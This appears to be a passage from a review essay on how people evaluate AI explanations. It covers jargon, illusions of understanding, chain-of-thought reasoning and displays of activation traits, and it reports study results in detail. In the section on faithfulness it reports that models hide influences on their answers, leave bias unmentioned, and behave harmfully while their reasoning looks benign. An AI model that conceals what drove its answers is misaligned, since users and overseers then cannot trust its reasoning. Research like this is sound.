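With ten people in each group, the difference between 8 and 6 is too small to mean anything, but the gap between the empty explanations and no explanation is large enough to take seriously. However, the empty explanations did have some content. One was that the mother would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it, which includes a claim about quality but no information about the calculation. Several participants cited the promised result when they explained their choice of lunch, so the experiment doesn't show that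 the word "because" alone would have persuaded people to choose the salad.

Technical language can also make an explanation seem better than it is. In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues reported that irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations of psychological findings more convincing. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants to examine when and why jargon has this effect. One of their explanations was about a candy that gives off light when crushed. The plain version was circular because it said only that crushing the candy can produce visible light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves.

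Adding jargon to circular explanations raised participants' satisfaction by 0.68 points, from an average of 2.81. Complete explanations, which described every step between cause and effect, averaged 4.40 without jargon. Adding jargon to these made no measurable difference to satisfaction and made them harder to comprehend. Cruz and Lombrozo concluded that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the unfamiliar words fill it. Even invented words raised satisfaction. When the researchers replaced "hydrolysis" with "dryholysis" in an explanation about food waste, participants still found it more satisfying than the version without jargon.

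These explanations came from natural science, and neither they nor the 2008 explanations used neural network terms. Applying the result to AI is therefore an inference, though the conditions seem similar. "The model gets the sum right because its transformer layers process the numbers" is circular, because the model's wrong answers also come from its layers processing the numbers. To test the effect, researchers could show people this sentence and a complete account of how a small network adds, each with and without the term "transformer layers". If Cruz and Lombrozo are right, the term should help only the circular explanation.

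### The illusion of understanding human decisions

In 2013 a US court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years of detention, partly because an algorithm rated him likely to reoffend. He appealed because the algorithm was proprietary, so nobody could examine how it had judged him. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) point out that judges do not have to explain how they reach such judgments either. They argue that people object less to a judge's hidden reasoning because they wrongly believe they understand it.

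In three experiments with about 400 people each, participants considered how either a person or an algorithm makes a decision. Half rated their understanding of the process, and the other half tried to explain it in detail before rating their understanding.

| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing a defendant's risk | 5.35 | 3.22 |
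| Algorithm assessing the same risk | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing the interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reading a scan | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading the scan | 3.17 | 2.61 |

When people hadn't first tried to explain, they claimed to understand the human much better than the algorithm. Trying to explain lowered both ratings, but the rating for the human fell more, and in the judge's case the gap almost disappeared.

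Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person makes it the same way. When they told participants that ordinary people find it very difficult to predict reoffending, participants felt less sure of how they would make the prediction, and the illusion about the judge shrank from 1.38 points to 0.48. The illusion about the algorithm did not measurably change. Asking people to list how they differ from a radiologist similarly reduced the illusion about the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36.

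This fits the theory of Epley and colleagues that people apply what they know about humans to unfamiliar things. The experiments did not cover chatbots, but the result suggests that if a chatbot seems human enough, its users may assume it reaches answers as they would, and so feel they understand it. A mechanistic account could weaken this false sense of understanding by making the chatbot seem less like them.

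In four experiments with 2,296 people, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found the same illusion in medicine and linked it to people's willingness to use algorithms. In the first experiment, participants rated their understanding of how a doctor examines skin scans for cancer at 5.08 before trying to explain it and 4.52 afterwards. For an algorithm, the ratings were 3.99 and 3.83.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by increasing people's felt understanding of the algorithm. They showed some participants a diagram of the algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles. In one experiment, this raised felt understanding of the algorithm from 4.20 to 5.71 and willingness to use it from 4.61 to 5.31, both about the same as for a doctor. In a second experiment, willingness to use the algorithm rose from 4.66 to 5.49, but people still preferred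 the doctor. Explaining how the doctor diagnoses moles did not make people less willing to use the doctor.

They also compared two Google ads for a real skin cancer app. One said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and the other that it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. The click rate was 3.29 percent for the first ad and 6.36 percent for the second. The second ad was also more specific about the product, which may itself have attracted clicks.

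One reply to worries about false understanding is that closing this gap corrects an unfair double standard. A patient who accepts a radiologist's diagnosis without knowing how the radiologist reached it has no good reason to refuse an algorithm's diagnosis only because she doesn't know how the algorithm reached it. She may be turning down a cheaper and more accurate diagnosis because she wrongly thinks she understands how the radiologist decides.

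This argument is strong when the correction lowers people's false confidence that they understand the human. People who try and fail to explain how a radiologist works have learned something true. The argument is weaker when the correction makes people more confident that they understand the algorithm, because that confidence may also be an illusion. A typical neural network learns from photographs during training and does not look them up afterwards, so the library in the diagram would be a simplification for such a system. The diagram shows roughly what the system is sensitive to, but a participant who rates her understanding at 5.71 out of 7 after seeing it has probably overrated it.

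A patient who understands a radiologist and an app equally poorly shouldn't necessarily be equally willing to use them, either. To choose between them, she needs to know how often each misses a cancer, and neither the diagram nor the ad included that. If the app is better, a false sense of understanding that leads her to use it helps her, but the same diagram would make her just as willing to use a bad app. She can also ask the radiologist questions and complain to a hospital about a mistake, which gives her some reason to treat the two differently even if she understands neither.

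### Explanations that a language model writes

Companies can now have a language model explain another system's charts in plain language. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested the effect of such explanations on 128 people. Participants saw seven charts explaining machine-learning models' predictions about subjects such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards, each once alone and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. After each viewing, they rated how much they agreed with "I understand how the model works" and with a statement of trust in the model's prediction, both on five-point scales.

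With the written explanations, average ratings of understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used such charts gained most. In a mediation analysis, the gain in felt understanding accounted for almost all of the gain in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points). But participants rated both at the same time, and the researchers did not vary understanding separately, so someone who simply liked the clearer page may have given both a higher score.

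Truss and colleagues did not measure actual understanding, because they asked no questions with right or wrong answers about the charts or the models. They acknowledge that the result could reflect either a better grasp of the information or an illusion of understanding.

The gain in felt understanding may not come entirely from learning, for two reasons. First, the explanations added much more text, but people spent only about 5 percent longer on those pages, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They may have needed less time to work out the chart, or they may have skimmed the text. Second, the largest gain, 0.53 points, was for a heatmap of a circuit board that highlights where the model found something unusual. A reader can learn from the text that yellow marks a suspicious area without learning how the model found it.

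The text for the heatmap also mentioned that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent in an earlier study. This is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help people understand how the system works. The researchers had instructed the language model to include accuracy improvements where they were available, so some of the extra trust may come from evidence of performance. An experiment that left those figures out could separate their effect from that of the explanation itself.

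Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes between explanations that seem understandable, explanations that match the model's computation and explanations that help people reach their goals. It includes the experiment by Warren and colleagues, which tested whether explanations help people reach their goals. In the experiment, 208 people saw a language model's verdicts on eight factual claims and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. Some saw reasons for the verdict, some saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and some saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open the two documents on which the model had based its verdict.

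Unlike Truss and colleagues, Warren and colleagues measured reliance and the accuracy of people's decisions, but they did not test whether people understood how the model worked. Such understanding may not matter much for this task. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the model was right. In early trials, the researchers asked only whether each claim was true, and people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the model and its explanations. The researchers then changed the question to make people consider the model.

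Participants used the documents less when they had a written explanation, although they went back to the documents if the explanation seemed flawed. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. False understanding could do harm this way, because users need to open the documents when the system gives a wrong verdict with a fluent explanation. A model's step-by-step reasoning may also lead people to check less.

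### Asking people to explain or predict

Trying to explain an AI system can reduce people's false sense of understanding it. Bonezzi and colleagues' participants rated their understanding of an algorithm between 0.56 and 1.21 points lower if they had first tried to explain it. They had received no information about how it worked, so the study tested the confidence people have before they see an explanation. Chromik and colleagues tested people's confidence after they had studied an explanation, and writing about the model lowered it for only some of them. In video calls, 48 percent lowered their rating after writing, compared with 25 percent of people working alone, whose average rating did not reliably fall.

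The difference is probably due to effort. The video-call group spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with 7 for the online group, and had also studied the explanations for longer. But the two groups came from different places, so the researcher's presence may not fully explain the difference. Ordinary users will usually be alone and in a hurry, so the online result is the better guide to what would happen if an app asked them to describe how it works.

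Predicting the model's output did not lower average ratings in either group. People can't tell that a prediction is wrong until they see the answer. Feedback was the only step that lowered ratings in both groups. After participants saw their results, 45 percent of the video-call group and 67 percent of the online group lowered their ratings.

People who become less confident that they understand something don't necessarily judge it better. *Broad effects of shallow understanding: Explaining an unrelated phenomenon exposes the illusion of explanatory depth* suggests that trying to explain one thing can make people less sure they understand another. If so, some of the drop reflects a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap. People who are less confident in general might reject more of a model's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones.

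Cruz and Lombrozo found a more selective effect, in which participants became better at spotting the explanations that had fooled them. After participants tried to write their own explanations, their satisfaction with circular explanations fell by 0.42 points if these contained jargon and rose by 0.13 points if they did not. Trying to answer a follow-up question also reduced how much jargon increased their satisfaction with circular explanations.

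For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to Chromik and colleagues' test would be to show users some questions, ask which ones the chatbot will get wrong, and then reveal its answers. Users would practise predicting errors, which they need to do when deciding whether to follow an answer, without having to learn how the chatbot works. Chromik and colleagues did not measure trust or reliance, so their results don't show whether this practice would improve users' decisions. Most of their participants, including 69 percent of those who worked alone, agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding, but this is again only what people felt.

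## What users conclude from a model's written reasoning

Many language models now work through a question in writing before they answer, without being asked to, and chatbots often show some of this text under a label such as "thinking". The text looks like an explanation, but researchers first used the technique to get better answers, not to inform users. A model's own words become part of the text it works from, so earlier steps can serve as notes. To multiply 23 by 17, for example, it can write that 20 × 17 is 340 and 3 × 17 is 51, and then it only has to add the two.

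Written reasoning can be part of how a model reaches its answer, but it is not a mechanistic account, because it gives reasons in ordinary language and leaves out the calculations that produced each word. Users may also see an edited version. OpenAI's GPT-5 shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, so *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) had to use a different model to test the effect of full reasoning. Some text that users read as reasoning comes after the answer and only justifies it.

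The text could still help a user tell right answers from wrong ones if the model's mistakes show up in it and the user notices them.

### Why users take it for a view of the mechanism

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Nine of them thought its responses included a fairly faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Four of the nine thought so because of the step-by-step form, and two because of the links to sources. Three participants, all knowledgeable about language models, firmly disagreed. One of them said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

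Users understandably mistake a model's written reasoning for a record of how it reached its answer, since a pupil who shows her working on a maths test has usually done the sum that way. Readers could also have taken the written steps themselves, and people tend to feel they understand a decision when they can imagine making it, as they did with the decisions of judges and radiologists.

### How faithful the text is

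*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a model's output as a series of reasoning sentences followed by an answer. The sentences can affect the answer even if they omit other things that affect it.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted sentences containing hints into three models' reasoning. The models processed these sentences as if they had generated them. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the answers, so the reasoning helped determine the answers rather than only justifying them afterwards. But when the researchers asked about the hints' influence, the models systematically failed to acknowledge it. A user who asks a chatbot what affected its answer may therefore get a misleading reply.

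The same paper cites earlier cases in which a model's written reasoning left out something important. Turpin and colleagues found that models gave biased answers without mentioning the bias in their reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models corrected errors in their reasoning without acknowledging them, and Baker and colleagues found that models could behave harmfully while their reasoning looked harmless.

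Readers have little chance of noticing this kind of omission. Suppose a model favours job applicants from a certain university, but its reasoning mentions only the applicants' experience. If the experience is real and relevant, every sentence is true and the argument has no gap. An auditor could change the university on an application and see whether the recommendation changed, but a user who sees one answer has nothing to compare it with.

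People are also poor judges of whether reasoning is faithful. For *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), researchers trained models on several kinds of reasoning text and asked people to rate the same kinds. Training on reasoning from R1, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, led to higher accuracy than training on summaries of it or explanations written afterwards. But people rated R1's reasoning as the least predictable, comprehensible and faithful, and the most demanding to read. They rated summaries as more faithful even though a summary is further from the model's process than the text it condenses, so they were probably rating how clear the text was.

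### How showing reasoning affects reliance

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people follow a model more when they see its reasoning. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. They first studied ten past applicants, each with ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience and a record of whether the company had hired them. For each new applicant, they made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. After 20 applicants, they also began to see a rating for personality fit, which affected the correct decision more than either other rating. The researchers told participants the AI did not have this rating.

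The first group saw only a message saying that the AI was thinking. The second saw one argument for the recommendation appear word by word, and the third saw three.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when participants also knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
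| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Participants agreed with the AI more when they saw its reasoning, and the length of the reasoning made no measurable difference. Extensive reasoning raised agreement by 2.0 points when participants knew only what the AI knew, and by 4.4 points when they had a good reason to overrule it. The researchers describe this as higher trust, although they measured reliance.

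Every group became more accurate after learning about personality fit, but the groups that saw reasoning improved less. They may still have ended up as accurate as the others, because Chen, Gao and Liang also report that reasoning modestly raised accuracy in the first phase. Extensive reasoning raised agreement with the recommendations by 2.0 points in that phase. Unless it also made people better at rejecting wrong recommendations, it can't have raised their accuracy by more than that. Their later gain was 3.2 points smaller than without reasoning, so their accuracy in the second phase must then have been at least 1.2 points lower. Extensive reasoning therefore probably did reduce final accuracy, though perhaps only slightly.

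After Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made a recommendation, the researchers used further prompts to condense its long reasoning into the versions shown to participants. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons supporting the decision, written in the first person "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". For the brief version, they ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Participants therefore read a polished, one-sided case. That may resemble the summaries in commercial chatbots, but the original text, with its doubts and dead ends, might have made people more cautious.

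A model's written reasoning can look convincing and still omit relevant evidence. In one example, the model's recommendation was to reject an applicant rated 1 for education and 3 for experience, because the company had rejected someone with equal experience and more education. But the ten past cases include two people who were both rated 3 for education and 2 for experience, and the company hired only one of them, so the two ratings were evidently not enough to determine who got the job. This is a good reason to give the recommendation less weight, but it is missing from the displayed reasoning.

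### Which flaws readers notice

In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 online workers each read a model's reasoning about one moral scenario, presented as a picture and a short text. The reasoning ended with a verdict that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail (a "hallucination"). Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

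| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants' trust in the system correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (0.82). Park and colleagues conclude that people often equate trust with agreeing with the outcome, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. Their results support a weaker claim, because contradictions and invented details did lower trust by about a point. The correlation also doesn't show whether participants trusted the system because it shared their opinion or accepted its verdict because the reasoning persuaded them, since the researchers did not ask for their opinions beforehand.

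People who missed an error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, almost as high as the rating for intact reasoning, while people who noticed one gave 1.99. In 27.5 percent of cases with missing steps, participants missed the error and also rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher, compared with 14.5 percent for contradictions and 13.0 percent for invented details.

Some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, which would not be a failure on their part. But omissions were also the most common flaw in six models' untampered reasoning, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 percent of it. These omissions were gaps in an argument. An unmentioned cause, like the applicant's university in the earlier example, should be harder to notice because the argument can be complete without it.

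The researchers also varied how confident the wording was. When the reasoning contained phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5 percent of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0 percent for neutral wording and 50.4 percent for hedged wording. Trust barely changed. These figures seem to include responses to intact reasoning, because they average about 46 percent, while the average for flawed reasoning alone was about 58 percent. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, rather than less careful in checking. But the effect was strongest for missing steps, so it probably did hide some real errors. Ordinary users may well notice fewer errors than the participants did, because nobody asks them to look.

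The layout of the reasoning may also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through classes at their university and showed them GPT-5's solutions to problems, laid out in six formats. They had inserted errors into some of the solutions.

| Format | Located the error | False alarms on correct solutions | Would rely on it (1–5) | Overall favourite |
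|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 | 22% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 | 22% |
| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 | 14% |

Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on every measure except preference. More people preferred a plan followed by a solution, but with that format participants located little more than half of the errors and often saw errors in correct solutions (false alarms). Each participant judged each format once in this task, in either a correct or a flawed version, so each percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgments. The difference between the lowest and highest false-alarm rates may be only about three people.

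Lim and colleagues present the reliance ratings as a measure of trust calibration. But participants gave those ratings for unaltered solutions with correct answers, where high trust is appropriate. So the ratings can't show whether participants would have trusted the solutions less if the reasoning had been wrong.

### Whether reasoning helps users judge their own work

Users have little reason to change how they use a model if they can't tell how well they are doing with its help. Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the US law school admission test and an AI assistant that got five of them right. Some participants saw only the assistant's answer to each problem, some saw the answer with a summary of its reasoning, and some saw the full reasoning followed by a button that revealed the answer.

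| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

All three groups overestimated their scores. The full-reasoning group did so most, because they scored lower than people who saw only answers but gave similar estimates of their own scores.

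The group that saw the full reasoning may have scored lower for some reason other than the amount of reasoning they saw. They used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that reveals all of its reasoning, while the other two groups used GPT-5. The researchers picked problems on which the two models scored equally, but one model may still have written more persuasively or made different mistakes. Comparing the group that saw summaries with the group that saw only answers avoids this problem, because both used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points without measurably changing how many problems people solved or how much they overestimated their scores.

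Fernandes and colleagues used a mediation analysis to examine why reasoning might lead to overestimation. Both full reasoning and summaries made the interaction more enjoyable, and people who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores more. Trust had no reliable effect of its own once the analysis included enjoyment. The researchers suggest that people mistake a smooth, pleasant experience for a sign that they are doing well. This is plausible, but their data can't cleanly separate enjoyment from trust. The two had a correlation of 0.65, and trust did carry an effect for full reasoning when the researchers analysed it separately. For summaries, the increase in overestimation that the analysis is meant to explain was too small to distinguish from zero.

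In their comments, 35 percent of the full-reasoning group described using the model as their main source of answers, and 21 percent described working out their own answer first and then comparing it with the model's. In the summary group, 28 percent described the first approach and 29 percent the second. A tenth of the full-reasoning group found the text a burden, including one person who asked the model to "dumb it down".

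The researchers recommend that chatbots ask users what they think before showing any reasoning, which may help but is unlikely to be enough. Chen, Gao and Liang made every participant commit to a decision first, and those who then saw reasoning still agreed with the AI more often.

### Whether visible thinking makes a chatbot seem more mind-like

The first-person style of written reasoning could also make a chatbot seem more human. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people ask a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. Before the advice, one group saw a panel showing a supportive thought for five seconds, such as that the chatbot aimed to provide "a safe and supportive environment". A second group saw a thought that emphasised expert knowledge, and a third saw no thinking.

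Supportive thinking raised ratings of the chatbot's emotional responsiveness from 35 to 49 out of 100 and its warmth from 4.01 to 4.71 out of 7. Expert thinking raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100. Neither measurably changed how competent the chatbot seemed.

None of these directly measures perceived mind. Some questions come close, such as whether the chatbot expressed emotions or understood the participant's intentions, but a person can agree that a chatbot expressed sympathy without thinking it felt any. In their comments, several people who saw supportive thinking compared the chatbot to a friend or called it "human", while others found its sympathy fake or patronising. People who saw expert thinking often compared the chatbot to a search engine or a textbook, so the effect seems to depend on what the thinking contains.

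At the end, participants also answered questions about whether chatbots have feelings and intelligence, and the three groups' answers did not measurably differ. Cox and colleagues used this to check that the groups were comparable. But participants had already seen the thinking by then, so the result also suggests that seeing it did little to change their general beliefs about chatbots' minds.

The thinking misled some people about how the system worked. One participant commented that it "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". In fact, the researchers had instructed a language model to write thoughts that emphasised expertise, and had generated the advice separately, using the same instructions for all three groups.

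### When the text exposes a mistake

Reading a model's text can also help people catch its errors. After their think-aloud study, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight difficult questions with help from Theta, the fictitious model later used in the video experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues. Theta was right about half of them. Its answers came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Without links, explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 percent and with wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 percent.

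Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contain contradictions. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed 69.7 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, 83.3 percent when it didn't, and about 73 percent when there was no explanation. The contradictions therefore did little more than cancel the extra reliance that an explanation otherwise created.

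Kim and colleagues had not added these contradictions deliberately, and the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. When Chen, Kim and colleagues added contradictions to right and wrong answers alike, people relied less on both and were no more accurate. Contradictions help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they are more common in wrong answers. In the 2025 materials, only the explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. But the researchers got those explanations by asking ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct, and a model may contradict itself more often when asked to defend a false claim than when it makes an ordinary mistake.

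Whether explanations improve decisions overall also depends on how often the model is right. The last two columns below assume that participants follow a model at the same rates as they followed Theta. One column is for a model that is right half the time, as Theta was, and the other is for a hypothetical model that is right 90 percent of the time.

| What users see | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | User's accuracy, model right 50% | User's accuracy, model right 90% |
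|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations improve accuracy in both cases, even though they lead people to accept more wrong answers. Sources are more useful than explanations until the model is right about 75 percent of the time, after which explanations are more useful. These figures are rough, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, and people might follow a better model more often. Where one wrong answer could do serious harm, sources alone would be safer than an explanation alone.

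## What users conclude from displays of a model's internal activations

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that affected its answer, such as a guess about the user's gender. An activation display is based on the model's internal calculations, so it could show that guess even if the model never writes it down. But users see a chart with a few labels rather than the calculations themselves, and researchers have decided what the chart measures and where each scale begins and ends.

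### How researchers turn activations into a score

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built scores for six traits of a chatbot, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). For empathy, they had the language model Claude write five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair asking for deep understanding and the other for detachment. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, then answered 40 questions under every instruction, such as how to support a friend who had just lost a job. The researchers discarded responses that another language model judged not to show the intended trait. They averaged the activations from the remaining empathetic responses, did the same for the detached ones, and subtracted the detached average from the empathetic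 one. This gave them a trait vector, *v*, which points from the average detached response toward the average empathetic one.

To score a new activation *a*, they calculate

*s* = (*a*·*v*) / ‖*v*‖²

The dot product *a*·*v* multiplies each number in *a* by the matching number in *v* and adds up the results. ‖*v*‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *v*. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If *a* = (3, 1) and *v* = (2, 0), the dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 and ‖*v*‖² is 4, so *s* = 1.5. The part of *a* that lies in the direction of *v* is one and a half times as long as *v*. The second number in *a* doesn't affect *s*, because *s* depends only on the activation's position along the direction of *v*.

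A score of 1.5 doesn't show that the reply will be empathetic. Suppose the average empathetic activation was (5, 1) and the average detached one was (3, 1). Then *v* is still (2, 0) and *a* = (3, 1) still scores 1.5, even though *a* is exactly the average detached activation. If the averages were instead (1, 1) and (−1, 1), *v* would be the same, but 1.5 would be far above the average empathetic activation's score of 0.5. The formula measures from zero, not from the midpoint between the two averages, so the sign of a score doesn't by itself show which average the activation is closer to.

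Before showing the scores to users, Karny and colleagues rescaled them. They simulated conversations designed to push each trait to its extremes, then divided positive scores by the highest score they found for that trait and negative scores by the lowest. If the highest score for empathy was 3, a score of 1.5 would appear as 50 percent "empathetic". This makes traits easier to compare, but a score of zero stays at zero.

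They also checked whether the scores followed the intended strength of a trait. Claude wrote instructions that expressed each trait at levels from 1 to 10. For every trait, a straight line relating level to score accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation in scores. Three people rated a sample of the instructions, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point on average. These results are good, but they compare the scores with the instructions the model received, not with how readers would judge its replies. The line would also fit equally well if the zero point of the scores were moved.

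### A dashboard of guesses about the user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier display, part of a chatbot called TalkTuner. A panel showed the model's current guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence percentage for each. Users could override a guess and see how the answer changed.

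TalkTuner used linear probes instead of differences between averages. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers chose characteristics for imaginary users and had language models write thousands of conversations with those users. They added a phrase such as "I think the gender of this user is" to the end of each conversation and trained a probe to predict the characteristic from the activations at that point. The best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time on conversations held back from training.

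A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the researchers also shifted the model's activations in the directions the probes had found. They then asked GPT-4 to match pairs of answers to the user characteristics they had set. It succeeded for 80 to 93 percent of the questions, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. With separate probes trained for the override controls, its success rate was 93 to 100 percent. In one unwelcome case, a chatbot that had suggested direct flights to Hawaii said there were none after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

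Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, got advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan from TalkTuner, a chatbot with a panel showing the model's guesses about the user. After six turns of conversation, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent). Some wrong guesses still helped explain the chatbot's behaviour. For example, one man who kept getting suggestions for dresses saw on the panel that the model had classified him as a woman.

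Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its picture of them was accurate. One reported trusting it more when the guess was right because it had "a correct opinion on me and what I'm looking for". But the panel often lowered trust by exposing stereotypes. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A fourth, a woman, also found the answers better with the male setting, and said it made her sad that the settings she needed didn't match her profile. When another participant set his status to low, the chatbot shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

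The drop in trust seems well founded, because participants had changed one setting and seen the answer get worse. The rise in trust is harder to justify. Correctly guessing a user's age may help a chatbot choose a more suitable exercise plan, but it is weak evidence that the plan is good. These findings come from interviews with a small, highly educated group, and the researchers did not measure whether participants followed good advice more often than bad.

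### A display for people who design chatbots

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested an earlier version of their trait display on 80 US adults. Participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted where it would fall on eight scales, such as sycophantic to honest. Then 42 saw a circular chart with longer wedges for stronger traits, and the other 38 saw only a list of definitions. Everyone talked to their chatbot for ten minutes and could revise its instructions at any time.

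The researchers split each of the eight scales into two opposite traits and compared participants' predictions with the activation scores. One trait, "toxic", never appeared in the scores. Participants misjudged 11 of the other 15 traits. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest, factual, funny and casual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious.

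The 11 mistakes overlap, because participants gave only eight ratings. Someone who rated a chatbot as funny when its score was on the serious side overestimated one trait and underestimated the other with a single answer. The same applies to casual and formal, and to honest and sycophantic. Participants also had a reasonable sense of which chatbots would have more of a trait, since their predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 traits (at 0.68 for empathy). They misjudged the level, which depends on how the researchers set the scale. Shorter instructions produced more extreme scores even when they meant the same thing, so two participants who asked for the same personality could get different readings. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting the ratings to the scale of the scores may also have made predictions look too extreme.

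Some of the scores may also have been inaccurate. In this version, the intended strength of a trait accounted for 73 to 90 percent of the variation in five of the scores, but only 34 percent for hallucination and a little over half for sycophancy. Participants who expected their chatbot to be more factual than its score indicated may therefore have been right.

The display had little effect on what people did. Those who saw it tried 1.64 different sets of instructions on average, compared with 1.58 for the others, and their finished chatbots scored similarly on every trait. They were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet they rated the display's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. They also trusted their chatbot more after using it, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13.

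### Whether the extra trust was earned

Karny and colleagues attribute the higher trust to "procedural transparency". In their view, users trusted the chatbot more because they had seen measurable evidence of how their instructions affected its activations. They also conclude that the display did not give users an inflated sense of control, because users' confidence in predicting the chatbot's behaviour did not rise.

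That result is equally consistent with users simply being impressed by the chart, which could lead them to trust a chatbot more without feeling better able to predict what it will do. In the diet app experiment, explanations with almost no content were enough to make most users say they trusted the app.

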